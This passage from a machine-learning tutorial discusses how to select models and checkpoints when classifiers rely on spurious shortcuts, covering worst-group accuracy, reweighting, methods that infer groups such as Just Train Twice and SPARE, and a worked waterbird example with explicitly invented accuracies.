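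Selection rules based on plausible assumptions have not reliably improved on ordinary validation so far. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) designed a rule that favoured training settings with high and consistent accuracy on left-out sources. He developed it on two image collections and fixed every detail before testing it on 14 targets from two other collections. It beat ordinary validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse on nine of the 14 targets. The average is too uncertain to rule out a useful gain, but without the separate test, Zaveri could not have known whether the rule worked more generally or only suited the first two collections.

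A few samples from the target task may help in deciding when to stop training. *Neural Coherence* (2025) reports that early stopping guided by such samples worked better than early stopping on validation data.

When the shortcut is known, the usual criterion is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut in a labelled validation set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses it to choose the settings and the stopping point. A different criterion can lead to a very different checkpoint. In *GRIT* (2025), worst-group accuracy usually selected a checkpoint from epochs 1 to 7, while accuracy weighted by the training proportions typically selected one from epochs 35 to 100.

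The accuracy of a single small group is noisy, so *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging accuracy over the three worst groups when there are many groups. Developers who plan to retrain the last layer should do so before they compare checkpoints, as *ProME* (2026) does. Otherwise they may reject a checkpoint with good internal features because of a last layer they were going to replace.

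### Rebalancing and reweighting

The most direct way to change the data is to collect more conflicting examples. If that is impossible, developers can discard some of the consistent ones or give the conflicting ones more weight in the loss. At a correlation strength of 95%, each conflicting example needs 19 times the weight of a consistent one for the two groups to count equally. Reweighting adds no new information, so a large network may memorise the few conflicting examples. It has no effect if the data contains no conflicting examples.

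Chou and Hoang's two-layer models showed that balance is not always the best target. A model that does well on one set of exceptions also may not do as well on others. In the experiments on hierarchical ambiguity sets, the performance of PDE, an existing method, fell by about 35% when the distribution within the minority group changed.

If no one has labelled the shortcut, the first step is to find the examples that conflict with it. Just Train Twice trains a model for a few epochs, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear more often. This works if the early model has learned the shortcut and little else.

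The early model's mistakes can include many examples that are consistent with the shortcut. Suppose 250 of 5,000 training images conflict with the shortcut, and the early model misclassifies 80% of those and 5% of the others. Its mistakes then include 200 conflicting images and about 238 consistent ones. If the network learns the core feature at the same time as the shortcut, as in Qiu and colleagues' staircase tasks, there may be no epoch at which the mistakes identify the conflicting examples well. If the first model trains for too long, it may memorise the conflicting examples and no longer get them wrong. Mislabelled images can also count as mistakes, and the second model will then give them extra weight.

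Yang and colleagues add that when such methods miss many conflicting examples, they have to give the few they find very large weights, which can strengthen a milder shortcut within that small group. Their method, SPARE, groups the examples of each class by the network's output in the first few epochs and samples more often from the smaller groups. On a subset of ImageNet with no known shortcuts, it raised accuracy on minority groups by up to 23.2% compared with other methods that infer the groups. Their theory predicts a clear separation only when the shortcut is strong and the consistent examples greatly outnumber the rest, so a weak shortcut may go unnoticed.

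Many of these methods also use a validation set with labelled groups to decide when to collect the mistakes and how much weight to give them. That makes it a selection set too, even if training used no group labels.

### A worked decision

The accuracies below are invented. A developer has trained a model for 100 epochs to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the validation images and in 50% of those in the shifted set and the final test set. Each set has 2,000 different birds.

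| Epoch | Validation | Shifted | Final test | Rule that selects this checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | |
| 5 | 93.6% | 54.0% | 53.7% | |
| 20 | 94.6% | 64.0% | 64.8% | |
| 40 | 93.8% | 92.0% | 90.3% | Highest shifted accuracy |
| 60 | 96.4% | 91.0% | 90.9% | Highest shifted accuracy within 1 point of the best validation accuracy |
| 100 | 97.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | Highest validation accuracy |

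Early stopping at the first drop in validation accuracy would have ended the run at epoch 40, just before the recovery, and kept the checkpoint from epoch 20. Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap would have kept the untrained network. Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure in real runs. When they chose checkpoints only by how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy on the source data, they got the untrained network about 95% of the time on one dataset, with a target accuracy of around 2%.

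The rule that combines both accuracies is a sensible default here. It avoids the relapse at epoch 100 and guards against an undertrained checkpoint like Srinivasan's. The 1-point limit would be too strict if the core feature were noisy. In the two-input example at the beginning, a model that gave up the shortcut entirely would lose 12.5 points of validation accuracy.

The best checkpoint also depends on where the developer will use the classifier. The epoch 60 checkpoint correctly classifies 97% of birds that match their background and 85% of those that don't, compared with 99% and 61% at epoch 100. The epoch 100 checkpoint has higher overall accuracy if more than about 92% of birds in use match their backgrounds, but its mistakes will be concentrated on the birds that don't.

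The developer should fix the rule before looking at the shifted accuracies, and score only the chosen checkpoint on the final test set. The table shows the other final-test results only for comparison. The difference of 0.6 points between epochs 40 and 60 is within the sampling error, so it does not show which rule is better. If the developer used this difference to choose a rule, the final test set would become another selection set, and an unbiased estimate would require a fourth set.
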